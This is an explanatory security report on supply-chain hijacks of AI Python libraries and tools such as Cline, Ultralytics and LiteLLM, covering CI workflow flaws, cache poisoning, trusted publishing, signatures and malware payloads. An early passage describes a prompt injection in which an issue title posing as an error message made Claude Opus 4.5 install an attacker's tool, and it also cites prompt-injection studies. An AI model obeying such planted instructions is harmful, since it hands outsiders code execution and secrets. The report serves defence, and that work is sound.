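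The workflow pasted the issue's title into the language model's instructions, which made it vulnerable to prompt injection, where a model follows instructions that an outsider has put in its input. The flaw resembles the one with branch names but is harder to fix. Passing a branch name through an environment variable reliably stops the shell from running it as a command, but developers have no equally reliable way to stop a model from following instructions in a title.

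Khan tested the attack on a copy of the repository. He wrote a title that imitated an error message and used it to tell the model, Claude Opus 4.5, to install a helper tool. The tool came from a commit he controlled and ran his commands during installation. The model installed it in every attempt.

This workflow could only read the repository and write to issues, and its only valuable secret was a key for Anthropic's service. But it shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. GitHub doesn't let a run overwrite an existing cache entry, but since November 2025 it had deleted the least recently used entries as soon as a repository's cache exceeded 10 gigabytes. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine entry, then save a malicious one under the same cache key. The nightly workflow would load it in a job that held Cline's publishing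 tokens.

The nightly tokens could also publish regular releases. Two of the three services that distribute Cline tie a token to the publisher, so it works for all of the publisher's products. The third, npm, ties a token to a package, and Cline used the same package for its nightly and regular versions. The company required a maintainer's approval in its regular release workflow, but a thief with a nightly token could upload a release without using that workflow.

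Khan reported the flaw privately to Cline on 1 January 2026, wrote three more times, and published it on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the developers had removed the vulnerable workflows and started to replace their tokens. The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working npm and OpenVSX tokens for Cline. He passed the warning on, and Cline answered that it had replaced all of them. But the developers had deleted the wrong npm token. They had checked npm's management page for organisations, which showed no active tokens but did not list the stolen one.

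On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It was identical to the previous version except for an added instruction to install OpenClaw, an AI assistant that carries out tasks on the user's computer. Cline released a replacement about eight hours later and revoked the right token. The malicious release did not affect Cline's extensions for code editors. Cline describes the payload as benign, although it installed a powerful program on people's computers without their permission.

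Khan and the company agree about the flaw and the failed token replacement, but how the thief obtained the token is less certain. Khan noticed odd failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February that matched traces of Cacheract, his published tool for demonstrating cache poisoning. He considers the issue workflow the most obvious way in, but could not confirm it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test before he announced the flaw and then used the same method.

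### How common are these weaknesses in AI projects?

Mitiga's *Inside the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the workflow files of 10,000 AI and machine-learning repositories on GitHub. It found script-injection flaws in 34 per cent of them, unsafe use of `pull_request_target` or a related trigger in 27 per cent, and borrowed steps without an exact pin in 68 per cent. Seventy per cent had at least one problem that Mitiga rated critical or high.

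A scan of workflow files often flags patterns that are harmless in context, so far fewer projects are easy to hijack than are flagged. Nesbitt ran zizmor, a free checking tool, on about 152,000 repositories that belong to PyPI packages and have GitHub workflows. Around 21,000 contained possible script injection. An attacker could control the inserted text in 1,396 of them. In 99 of those, the workflow also ran on an event, such as a new issue or comment, that always gives it access to secrets. Checking permissions left ten in which the same job held both a token that could write to the repository and a stored PyPI credential.

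Nesbitt found that about 5 per cent of the repositories had risky triggers and 14 per cent had possible script injection, both far below Mitiga's figures for AI projects. AI developers may be less careful than other Python developers, but the two scans also used different tools and definitions, and Mitiga sells security services. The combination that exposed Ultralytics, a risky trigger plus a cache that a release job reuses, appeared in 1,348 of the repositories Nesbitt scanned, or just under 1 per cent.

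Many projects now run AI tools in their workflows, as Cline did. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) identified 13,392 workflows, both safe and vulnerable, that call such a tool directly. *GitInject* (2026) tested eleven prompt-injection attacks against AI services from four providers in real but isolated GitHub repositories. At least one attack succeeded against each provider, so a different model might not have protected Cline.

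Attackers can also use AI to exploit these flaws. Datadog's *Case for GitHub Actions security* describes `hackerbot-claw`, an AI-powered campaign that ran its own code in more than half of the repositories it targeted.

### Which defence answers which weakness?

| Weakness | Defence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A workflow with access to secrets runs a stranger's code | Use the `pull_request` trigger, which withholds the secrets | Some tests need secrets and require a different design |
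| A branch name, title or comment becomes part of a command | Pass the text through an environment variable | A language model may still obey the text |
| A stranger's job runs on a permanent build machine | Require approval for all outside contributors, and use a fresh machine for each job | The person who approves may miss a malicious change |
| Someone moves the tag of a borrowed step to malicious code | Pin the step to its full commit hash | The step may download other tools that have no pin |
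| A release build reuses altered files | Don't restore caches in release builds | Builds take longer |
| Tests or build tools can read the publishing credential | Build and publish in separate jobs | The build job can still produce a malicious package |
| An AI assistant runs commands for strangers | Let it only read files and reply to issues | Its replies may still be wrong or manipulated |

Keeping caches out of the release build would have stopped the first two malicious Ultralytics releases. Building and publishing in separate jobs would not have been enough, because the attacker's code entered during the build and the publishing job would have uploaded the altered package. Separate jobs do protect the publishing credential from tools like the scanner that exposed LiteLLM's. Nesbitt recommends a publishing job that does little more than fetch the finished package and upload it.

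Trusted publishing doesn't replace either precaution. According to Nesbitt, attackers in May 2026 used a poisoned cache to get code into the publishing jobs of `mistralai`, the Python library of the French AI company Mistral, and `guardrails-ai`, a library for checking models' output. The code then copied the short-lived credential used for trusted publishing from the build machine's memory. Nesbitt also notes that `mistralai` still had a stored token, so the attackers may have had two ways to publish that library.

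A project can also require approval for each release. To do this, it puts its publishing job in a GitHub environment, whose settings can require a named person to approve each run, and tells PyPI to accept uploads only from that environment. This could have stopped the April 2026 hijack of `elementary-data`, another Python package. An attacker posted a comment containing a command that started the project's real publishing workflow, and a malicious version was on PyPI ten minutes later. Approval would have helped Ultralytics less, because the person approving the release would have seen only clean source code.

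Projects omit pinning more often than any other defence. Among the PyPI repositories that use third-party steps, 91 per cent leave at least one without an exact pin. But a pin covers only the step's own files. Nesbitt found that `cibuildwheel`, a popular tool for building libraries with compiled parts, downloads software from seven other hosts without checking any hashes.

GitHub has recently built some of these defences into its defaults. GitHub (2026) announced on 18 June that its standard step for fetching code would reject code from a stranger's pull request in the most common unsafe setups. The new version doesn't block code that a workflow fetches with other commands, or workflows triggered by a comment. Projects that use a general label such as `v4` were due to get the change automatically in July, but those that had pinned the step to a commit hash have to upgrade it themselves.

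A second change, described in GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), stops runs that outsiders can start from writing to the default branch's cache, though they can still read it. This closes the route used against Ultralytics and the one Khan described at Cline, unless a project switches the protection off. Runs that start when a maintainer adds code can still write to the cache, so a malicious library installed during one could poison a later release.

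GitHub also planned to block `pull_request_target` in many public repositories from 2 December 2026 unless their owners explicitly allow it. Such defaults matter because maintainers' attention fades. Nesbitt scanned PyPI's most critical projects three times in spring 2026. The number of weaknesses fell by about 15 per cent between 6 and 28 April, a period that included the `elementary-data` hijack, but had risen slightly by 11 May.

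## What does a valid signature prove about a release?

The first two malicious Ultralytics releases had valid signatures because the project's own workflow had built and uploaded them. A digital signature shows that a file has not changed since it was signed and which key or account signed it, but not that the file is safe. On PyPI the signer is normally a workflow rather than a person, so the value of a signature depends on how PyPI recognises a workflow and on who can change what that workflow does.

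### How a workflow uploads without a stored token

Trusted publishing begins with a one-time setup. A project's owner tells PyPI which GitHub repository and which workflow file may upload releases, and can also name a GitHub environment, which can require a person's approval. Each release then goes through five steps:

1. The publishing job asks GitHub for an identity token. The workflow file has to give the job permission to do this.
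2. GitHub issues the token, a short signed text that names the repository, the workflow, the commit and any environment.
3. The job sends the identity token to PyPI. PyPI verifies GitHub's signature, makes sure that the token hasn't expired, and compares the names in it with the ones the owner registered.
4. If they match, PyPI sends back an upload token that works only for the projects registered to that workflow and expires after 15 minutes.
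5. The job uploads the package with this token.

The build settings no longer contain a permanent PyPI token that an attacker could copy and use days later from another computer, as happened to LiteLLM in March.

PyPI checks which workflow is uploading the release, but not who started or last edited that workflow. Anyone who can edit the registered workflow can therefore publish. An approval rule in a GitHub environment closes this gap only if the owner has also named the environment in PyPI's settings. Otherwise, an attacker could delete the line that assigns the job to the environment, and PyPI would still accept the upload. In its analysis of the Ultralytics attack, PyPI noted that it didn't warn projects when their workflow used an environment missing from their PyPI settings, and that maintainers could easily miss this. The missing setting played no part in that attack, but PyPI opened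 an issue to address the problem.

### What an attestation contains

Projects that use the standard GitHub step for trusted publishing also get an attestation for each file, without any extra work. Its main entries look like this, with invented values:

```
file         examplelib-2.1.0-py3-none-any.whl
sha256       9c1e47...
repository   github.com/example-org/examplelib
workflow     .github/workflows/release.yml
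commit       4be07d...
```

The workflow signs this record through Sigstore, a free public signing service. The publishing job creates a new pair of keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking signatures. It sends Sigstore an identity token from GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, stating that the public key belongs to that workflow in that repository. The job signs the record and discards the private key, so nobody can steal it later.

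The signature and certificate also go into a transparency log, a public list designed so that outsiders can detect any attempt to change or remove an old entry. An intruder who deletes a workflow's run history from GitHub can't also delete the log entry. The job then uploads the attestation with the package, and PyPI accepts the attestation only if it comes from the registered workflow.

Suppose a user has downloaded the file in the example and wants to check where it came from.

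- She computes the file's SHA-256 hash. It begins with `9c1e47`, as in the record, so she has the same file that the workflow signed.
- Her checking tool confirms that the signature fits the public key, that Sigstore issued the certificate, and that the log contains the entry.
- She compares the repository with the one named in the project's documentation. An attestation from `examp1e-org/examplelib`, with a digit in place of a letter, could have an equally valid signature, but it would belong to somebody else's project.
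- She looks at the workflow. The project uses `release.yml` for its releases. If the record named `test.yml`, someone would have published from a workflow intended for tests.

She now knows that the expected workflow in the expected repository published this exact file. She can also read the repository as it stood at the recorded commit. But the record doesn't list the tools, cached files or other repositories the workflow used, or name the person who started the run.

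Few users do any of this by hand. In December 2024 PyPI said that tools had yet to adopt checks at installation, and in 2025 the two most common installers, pip and uv, still didn't check attestations by default. They can't refuse every file that lacks one, because many honest projects still upload with API tokens. PyPI allows this partly because some build services don't support trusted publishing.

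A more practical rule would be to compare each new release with the project's earlier ones. The installer would record the usual repository and workflow, and stop if a release came from somewhere else or had no attestation. The standard format for Python lock files, `pylock.toml`, has a field for this expected origin.

### How attestations helped at Ultralytics

The attestations and Sigstore's log for the malicious Ultralytics releases, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, showed that the project's existing GitHub workflow had published both versions. PyPI could therefore rule out a direct upload with an API token. The malicious code was either in the source repository or added during the build, and investigators later traced it to the build cache.

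Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations and no matching activity in the source repository, which suggested that the attacker had published them with the leftover API token. The missing attestations were useful evidence only because the project's releases normally had them.

An installer that compared each release's origin with that of earlier releases would have blocked this second pair but accepted the first, whose origin was as expected. PyPI also concluded that if a project keeps publishing through trusted publishing while an API token goes unused, the project probably no longer needs the token and can revoke it. PyPI opened an issue to act on this too.

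### The LiteLLM attack of October 2026

After the March hijack, LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release process. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* listed trusted publishing, a separate repository for releases, and container image version tags that nobody can move after publication. The project also began to sign its images so users could "independently verify they came from us". Seven months later, an attacker published a malicious version through the rebuilt process.

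*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives the fullest account. Jensen is LiteLLM's director of security and Wang is one of its engineers. Their account replaces the company's first explanation, that the attacker had probably found GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal server exposed to the internet. Early reports, such as the Korean summary *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), still contain that explanation.

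The attack began with the master key that LiteLLM's developers had exposed on 27 May in the public repository `lite-harness` and never revoked. They had overwritten the commit that contained the key, which removed it from the branch's visible history, but GitHub can still show an overwritten commit to anyone who has its hash. The key gave access to a running copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents wrote code and proposed changes on GitHub.

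The agents needed permission to open pull requests. The developers had given the platform a token from GitHub's command-line tool that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation. Nobody had narrowed its permissions, so whoever held it had the owner's access to every repository. The agents could have used a separate automated account with a few permissions instead. GitHub normally requires owners to prove their identity again before making sensitive changes, but not when a request comes with this kind of token.

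On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and copied the owner's token. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that at 22:11 and 22:12 UTC the attacker added workflows to temporary branches in two repositories, `BerriAI/litellm` and `BerriAI/litellm-auto`. The workflows collected secrets available to the build machines and sent them to a web address the attacker controlled.

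This gave the attacker the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights, as well as credentials for several internal systems. On those systems, the attacker mainly looked for keys to AI companies' model services. The attacker deleted the records of both workflow runs within minutes, but the security company Socket still found evidence of them. Two days after the malicious release, Zanki (2026) published that evidence in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack*.

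To publish through the official pipeline, the attacker had to change where the pipeline got its source code. The attacker first tried the ordinary review process, but only a few people could approve changes to the release repository, and the attacker couldn't get the change approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to override and disable the repository's protections and push the change directly.

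This happened on 21 October between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC. The pipeline now fetched its code from `Berri-AI/litellm`, a repository the attacker had set up, instead of `BerriAI/litellm`.

A release also needed approval. Ordinarily an authorised engineer starts it, and a special account that works only from one physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week the company had relaxed this rule so it could publish fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the approval rule. They believe the attacker used separate tokens to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit log.

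At 11:39 UTC (4:39 a.m. Pacific), the pipeline began publishing LiteLLM 1.107.0, which contained code that steals credentials. The container images followed at 11:46, and a few minutes later the attacker deleted the pipeline's run records.

### What the LiteLLM signatures proved

LiteLLM instructed users to check a container image's signature against the project's public key. The official pipeline had signed the malicious images, so they would presumably have passed. The checking tool would have correctly reported that it had verified the signatures against the specified key.

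LiteLLM replaced the signing key on 23 October. By 15 November it had switched new releases from a stored key to short-lived certificates like those behind PyPI's attestations. This removes a key that someone could steal, but it would not have exposed the October attack, because LiteLLM's own workflow would still have done the signing.

It isn't clear whether LiteLLM 1.107.0 had a PyPI attestation or, if it did, what the attestation recorded. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the signature and origin looked correct, but quoted no attestation. In March, Dholakia had listed build provenance, a fuller signed record of how a package was made, as future work. The release could still have had a simpler attestation, because the standard upload step produces those automatically.

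If 1.107.0 had an attestation, it probably included the hash of the malicious file and the names of LiteLLM's real release repository and release workflow. The commit it listed would have been from the release repository, because the workflow ran there. It need not have mentioned `BerriAI/litellm` or the hyphenated lookalike. Someone who had access to the release repository and knew to look could have followed the commit and found the hyphenated name in the altered release settings.

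So a signature of this kind shows which pipeline produced a file, but not whether the people controlling the pipeline are entitled to. This contradicts a claim that the company Mozilla.ai made for trusted publishing earlier in 2026. Its *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) describes how it publishes any-llm, its alternative to LiteLLM. No any-llm maintainer has a PyPI token, and all releases go through one workflow, so Mozilla.ai concluded that nobody could use a compromised developer account to publish a malicious package.

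That is true of a direct upload to PyPI, but someone who steals a GitHub account with enough rights may be able to change what the workflow builds. Mozilla.ai may have other rules that prevent this, but trusted publishing alone doesn't.

Trusted publishing still made the October attack harder. In March the attackers needed only one PyPI token to upload a file built anywhere. In October PyPI would have refused an upload from the attacker's own repository, because LiteLLM had not registered it. The attacker instead had to override protections, change the release repository and run the official workflow. This was possible because one forgotten key led to an account with permission to do all three, but each step created a record that someone could have noticed. Trusted publishing would also have blocked the direct uploads to durabletask and pantheon-agents, which used stolen tokens, if the packages'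 owners had revoked the old tokens.

### Comparing the release with its source

Besides checking the signature, a user can check whether the package matches the project's public code. Singh (2026) did this for the security company SafeDep in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, comparing every file in the release's source archive with the official repository. The archive matched a commit made at 08:50 UTC that morning, except for five files.

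Four of the five had gained the same harmless line, which also appears in genuine LiteLLM releases. The fifth was `pyproject.toml`, the file with the build settings. It had an extra line:

```
data = "cook"
```

This line told the build tool to copy a folder called `cook`, which contained the malicious programs, into the finished wheels. The folder was missing from the source archive, so the line was the only visible sign of the programs there. Singh found neither the line nor the folder in any public commit of the official repository.

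The comparison exposed the attack, but it would be hard to run automatically before every installation. Genuine LiteLLM releases also differ slightly from their source, so a tool would have to separate normal differences from suspicious ones. Choosing the right commit was difficult too, because the official tag `v1.107.0` pointed to an earlier commit, made at 06:59, whose settings gave the version number as 1.108.0. A user who compared the package with the tag would have found several differences unrelated to the malicious code.

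A signed record of every repository used in the build would make the check easier. A program that looked for the exact name `BerriAI/litellm` would have rejected the hyphenated copy, though a person might have overlooked the hyphen.

Comparing a release with the official repository also can't catch malicious code that is already in the repository. With the owner's token, the October attacker could have put the code there too. Other developers would then have been more likely to see it, which may be why the attacker used a separate repository.

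### Rebuilding the package independently

Someone outside the project can fetch the official source code, build the package on different machines, and compare the result with the file on PyPI. Rebuilding LiteLLM 1.107.0 this way would have produced wheels without the `cook` files. A rebuild would also have revealed the first Ultralytics attack, because without the poisoned cache, two files would have differed from the altered versions on PyPI.

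A mismatch doesn't always mean an attack. Two legitimate builds of the same code can differ because they record different times, use different compiler versions or store files in a different order. Developers can make a build reproducible by removing these differences, so that anyone who follows the same instructions gets an identical file. This usually takes more work for libraries with compiled parts, such as LiteLLM, whose version 1.107.0 came as seven wheels for Linux, macOS and Windows.

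Whoever rebuilds the package must also choose the source independently. A rebuild from `Berri-AI/litellm` would have produced the malicious package again, and the match would have looked reassuring. Build tools must be chosen independently too, because if both builds download the same hijacked compiler or library, both may contain the same malicious code.

Individual users are unlikely to rebuild everything they install, but a shared service can do it for them. Google's OSS Rebuild, announced in 2025, rebuilds popular packages from PyPI and other indexes and publishes signed records of the results. Such a service takes time, however, and LiteLLM 1.107.0 was on PyPI for less than two hours, so a rebuild would mostly have helped users with a dependency cooldown.

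### Approval from a separate device

LiteLLM's usual approval rule might have stopped the October attacker. The approving account worked only from a device in the office, which the attacker could not have operated with stolen GitHub tokens. A 4:30 a.m. approval request would also have looked odd to anyone who saw it.

The temporary rule was much weaker. It required approval from two engineers, but the attacker had stolen both of their tokens from the same build system. A second approval adds real protection only if stealing the first engineer's credential doesn't also expose the second's.

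The approver also needs to see information that would reveal the attack. A careful approver could have spotted the extra hyphen if the LiteLLM request had shown the source repository's name, but not if it had shown only the version number.

Even the office device would not have stopped an attacker who removed the rule requiring it. The attacker had already done the equivalent in the release repository, using the owner's token to disable the strict approvals that had blocked the change. Any approval rule that one owner can cancel is only as secure as that owner's account and tokens.

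### Rules that one owner cannot switch off

A rule can withstand the theft of an owner's token only if it depends on something that owner doesn't control. A company could keep its release repository in a separate GitHub organisation with a different owner, whose credentials never reach the ordinary build machines. Or the package index could require a second person to confirm each release with a hardware key before the files become public. Either way, the October attacker would have needed to steal something else.

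A delay could help too. If an owner's decision to disable a protection took effect only after a day, and the other maintainers received a warning, they could cancel it. At LiteLLM, 1.107.0 was published about an hour and a half after the changes to the release pipeline began, during the middle of the night in California.

Projects that use these arrangements need a way to recover access when devices break or people leave, and an attacker can target the recovery process instead. When LiteLLM needed to recover access in October, it removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account that it was confident the attacker had not reached, and temporarily made that account an owner.

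Strict rules also slow down urgent fixes, which is why LiteLLM had relaxed its own rule that week. Many open-source libraries have only one active maintainer, so nobody else can give a second approval. That maintainer can still keep the approving key on a separate device, which at least stops a thief from publishing with only a copied token.

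## What does a hijacked library release achieve, and how soon is it noticed?

A library runs with the permissions of the person who installed it, so the malicious code in a hijacked release (the payload) can read that person's files, use the computer's processor and send data over the internet. In the best-documented hijacks of AI libraries, attackers used this access to mine cryptocurrency, steal keys and try to infect other packages. PyPI or the project blocked each malicious version within a day, but that left time for many thousands of downloads.

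### Mining, theft and attempts to spread

The first malicious versions of Ultralytics, in December 2024, installed a miner for the cryptocurrency Monero. A miner earns coins for the attacker by performing long calculations, while the victim pays for the electricity or the rented computer. Schulz and colleagues found that the added code ran when a program created a YOLO model. It checked the type of computer, downloaded a suitable miner for Linux or recent Macs, started it in the background and deleted the downloaded file.

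In the second wave, the attacker first released version 8.3.45, which sent out information as soon as a program imported it. This included a list of the files in the current folder and the machine's environment variables, where build machines often keep their tokens. Three quarters of an hour later, the attacker published 8.3.46, which again installed a miner, but only on Linux. Schulz and colleagues believe the attacker had used 8.3.45 to study which machines ran the library.

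The LiteLLM attackers wanted credentials. According to LiteLLM, the March payload searched for environment variables, cloud keys, database passwords, SSH keys (which give access to other computers) and tokens for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that contained LiteLLM's name but didn't belong to the project.

Singh found that the October payload also collected browser passwords, tokens for AI tools, and the AI service keys that LiteLLM keeps in its database. A second part ran in the background. Every hour it read a server address from a file on GitHub, repeated the theft, and downloaded and ran code from that server. The attacker could therefore give infected machines new instructions without publishing another release. Installing a clean version of LiteLLM doesn't stop this part once it has started. Martin reported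 that LiteLLM advised affected users to change every password and access key that an infected computer could reach.

The Lightning payload of April 2026 stole developers' credentials, cloud secrets and cryptocurrency wallets, and also had code for infecting other packages, according to Makari's *Popular PyTorch Lightning Package Compromised by Mini Shai-Hulud*.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that Mini Shai-Hulud is a form of the worm that had attacked JavaScript packages related to the software company SAP the day before. The worm was written in JavaScript, so the malicious Python library first downloaded Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. Endor Labs lists an infected version of the JavaScript package `intercom-client` in the same wave, but that doesn't establish that a token stolen through Lightning led to that infection.

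### Code that runs whenever Python starts

Normally a library's code runs only when a program imports it. The Lightning attackers put their code in the first file that Python loads on import, so any training script with the line `import lightning` ran it immediately. The code would not have run for someone who installed the library but never imported it.

A malicious package can also include two kinds of startup file, which run earlier. Pip puts libraries in a folder called `site-packages`, and each time Python starts, it looks there for files ending in `.pth`. These usually list extra folders where Python should search for libraries, but Python executes any line that begins with the word `import`. Python also loads a file called `sitecustomize.py` if it finds one, a feature that lets administrators apply their own settings.

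Suppose a build machine installs a hijacked LiteLLM because another library depends on it. The installation only copies files. The machine then runs a code formatter that is written in Python and has nothing to do with AI. When Python starts, it reads the `.pth` file and runs the attacker's code before the formatter does anything. Running `pip` again would have the same result, because pip is also a Python program.

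The March attackers added this method in their second release. In the first, LiteLLM 1.82.7, the payload was in the code of the gateway, the server through which a company sends its requests to AI models. Version 1.82.8 kept that code and added a `.pth` file. Anyone working out who was affected by searching for programs that import LiteLLM would therefore miss many of the machines where the payload ran. The October release had both kinds of startup file.

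### Keys on gateways and training machines

A company that uses several AI providers can run one LiteLLM gateway for all of them. The company's programs send requests to the gateway, which adds the right provider's key, forwards each request and records its cost. One server may therefore hold the company's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* notes that an attacker who compromises the library can take such keys without breaking into any provider. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, reports in *Three’s a Crowd* that LiteLLM is present in 36 per cent of the cloud environments in its data.

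Training machines hold other credentials. A training job may need cloud storage credentials to read its data and save checkpoints, and a developer who publishes the trained model may have left a Hugging Face write token on the same disk.

Some machines store no cloud key because the cloud provider assigns the machine a role with certain permissions. Programs on the machine can then request temporary credentials from a local service called the metadata service. Cornelißen reports that the October payload requested these credentials too. Keeping keys off the disk would therefore not have protected a machine with such a role.

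Wiz found that the October attacker was testing stolen logins for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, within about four and a half hours of the upload. Martin, who reported the finding, writes that the attacker wanted to see which of Amazon's AI models each account could use. Wiz said this fitted a pattern known as LLMjacking, which *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) explains as using someone else's credentials to run AI requests at their expense.

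The tests began less than three hours after PyPI blocked the release. A user in Europe who installed it at lunchtime and read about the attack the next morning would have changed their keys too late to prevent the tests. It is unclear how much the attacker gained. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a break-in linked to the release.

### Times of discovery and removal

The table measures times from the upload of each attack's first malicious version, unless it states otherwise.

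The Ultralytics times come from Snyk. The first public report came from a user of Google Colab, a service for running Python on Google's computers, who complained that Google had blocked their account for mining. BeyondMachines puts the library's downloads at more than 260,000 in 24 hours, but that figure covers all versions.

The times for LiteLLM in March and telnyx come from PyPI. PyPI gives LiteLLM's exposure window (the time between publication and removal) as two hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM's own notice gives about 40 minutes, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives about three hours. PyPI's figure is the most reliable because PyPI runs the index and carried out the quarantine.

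Hopper (2026) reports that the security company Socket flagged both Lightning versions 18 minutes after upload, and that PyPI had blocked the project by the time he published his account the same day. OSV's copy of the project's advisory gives no times.

The October times come from Jensen and Wang, who write that LiteLLM learned of the malicious release shortly before 13:00 UTC. The container images stayed online almost an hour longer than the PyPI release because the company had to wake the people with access to them. Until the images were taken offline, the tags `latest` and `main-stable` pointed to malicious images, according to Cornelißen. The download figure comes from Wiz, as reported by Martin.

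| Attack | First report | Exposure window | Downloads of malicious versions | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | 2 h 55 min | 12 h 24 min for 8.3.41, then 1 h, 8 h 27 min and 7 h 42 min for the later versions | No separate count | Blocked Colab accounts, overworked processors and a mismatch with the public source |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 1 h 19 min | 2 h 32 min | More than 119,000 | A developer's computer ran out of memory |
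| telnyx, March 2026 | 1 h 45 min | 3 h 42 min | No count | Reports to PyPI, including some from trusted reporters |
| Lightning, April 2026 | 18 min | Less than a day | No separate count; the library averages 311,000 a day | Socket flagged the new versions |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 1 h 20 min, when the project became aware | 1 h 44 min on PyPI, 2 h 41 min for container images | About 49,000 | Unknown |

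### What the download counts mean

PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations took the newest version in March follows from comparing the downloads with the usual rate:

```
119,000 downloads / 152 minutes           = about 780 a minute
15 to 20 million a week / 10,080 minutes  = about 1,500 to 2,000 a minute

780 / 2,000 = 39%
780 / 1,500 = 52%
```

The other installations presumably used an older version because someone had pinned it, or because another library's requirements ruled out the new one.

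PyPI's estimate assumes that people were installing LiteLLM at the weekly average rate during the attack. The attack took place on a Tuesday between 10:39 and about 13:11 UTC, which is during working hours in Europe and early morning in California. The estimated share is too high if installs at that time of the week are usually above the average, and too low if they are usually below it.

In October there were about 49,000 downloads in 104 minutes, or roughly 470 a minute, 40 per cent fewer than in March. This is weak evidence that users had become more careful after the first attack, perhaps by pinning their versions. The number of ordinary installations may also have changed in those seven months, and Wiz may have counted downloads differently from PyPI.

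These figures may be higher or lower than the number of infected machines. Automated builds download the same release repeatedly, and security companies download new releases to inspect them. But one download can put the library on many machines. If a developer installs the library while building a container image, the company may run that image on a hundred servers, none of which downloads the library from PyPI.

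The second Ultralytics wave shows how much of this traffic is automatic. Version 8.3.45 sent stolen data to a free web service that stored only the first 100 requests, which Schulz and colleagues could read. The first request from a Linux machine arrived 51 seconds after the upload, and the service reached its limit 43 seconds later.

Each run of the code sent two requests, so the 100 requests represent about 50 runs. Of the 100 requests, 44 came from GitHub's build service. All 100 came from only 24 internet addresses, but this doesn't give the number of machines, since many machines can share an address. Automated builds appear to have been running the malicious code within a minute or two of its publication, before any person could have read it.

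Estimates of how many organisations were affected are rougher still. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) also gives CloudSEK's figure of more than 2,500 organisations for LiteLLM's March releases. Krebs wrote of stolen secrets, while Ofonagoro wrote only that the releases may have exposed credentials. These claims differ because a payload can run on a machine without sending anything out, for instance if a firewall blocks it.

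Ofonagoro also mentions hundreds of thousands of release and testing pipelines, which is more than the number of downloads PyPI counted. Some pipelines may have installed LiteLLM from a company's own copy, or the figure may include pipelines that an attacker could have reached with the stolen credentials. The figure is therefore not a reliable count of the pipelines that ran the malware.

### Malware reports and quarantine

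PyPI learns of most hijacked releases from outsiders. Since 2024, users have been able to report malware from each project's page, and PyPI works with security researchers who scan new packages and report problems through a faster channel. Users sent 13 reports about LiteLLM in March.

If a report looks credible, PyPI's administrators can quarantine the project, which marks it as potentially harmful so that people can't easily install it while somebody investigates (PyPI (2024)). Hopper notes that PyPI quarantined the entire Lightning project, not just the two malicious versions. This is safer when nobody yet knows which versions are affected, but it can interrupt work for people who need a clean one.

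Mistaken reports could therefore do harm, and scanners make mistakes. During the Ultralytics attack, a user noticed that scanners on Hugging Face had marked several of the company's models as malicious. Schulz and colleagues examined the models and concluded that the scanners had reacted to a common Python function that served a legitimate purpose in them.

PyPI can also quarantine a project automatically when it receives enough reports, giving more weight to those from people it trusts. This stopped the malicious telnyx releases, but it took one hour and 57 minutes from the first report, compared with one hour and 12 minutes for LiteLLM. PyPI does not explain the difference, but a less popular library may take longer to collect enough reports.

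Even an immediate response to the first report would have prevented only about half of the downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions. At 780 downloads a minute, users had downloaded them around 62,000 times before anyone reported them. That number would fall only if someone found the problem sooner or fewer users installed a release in its first hour.

Quarantine also leaves existing copies in place. Endor Labs warned Lightning users to clear pip's cache before reinstalling the library, because pip might otherwise take the malicious version from disk. Container images that included the payload when they were built during the attack keep it until someone rebuilds them. LiteLLM's official image was not affected in March because its developers had pinned the versions of the libraries it contains.

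### Dependency cooldowns

With a dependency cooldown, an installer skips very new versions. In uv, two lines set a cooldown of three days:

```
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"
```

PyPI announced an equivalent setting for pip 26.1. A user with a three-day cooldown who installed LiteLLM on 24 March would have received the newest version at least three days old, because 1.82.8 was removed before it reached that age. A one-day cooldown would have been enough to avoid all five attacks in the table.

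The main drawback of cooldowns is that they delay urgent fixes as long as any other release. PyPI therefore recommends combining them with a tool that watches for known security flaws. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates automatically, ignore the cooldown for security fixes by default. Users can also switch the cooldown off for a single installation.

Skipping a cooldown to get a fix also carries a risk. Anyone who did so for Ultralytics 8.3.42, which was meant as a fix, would have installed the miner.

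One objection to a three-day wait is that if everyone adopted it, an attack might go unnoticed until the fourth day and then reach everyone at once. Whether this would happen depends on whether malicious releases are discovered by people who have installed them or by people and programs that inspect new packages without using them.

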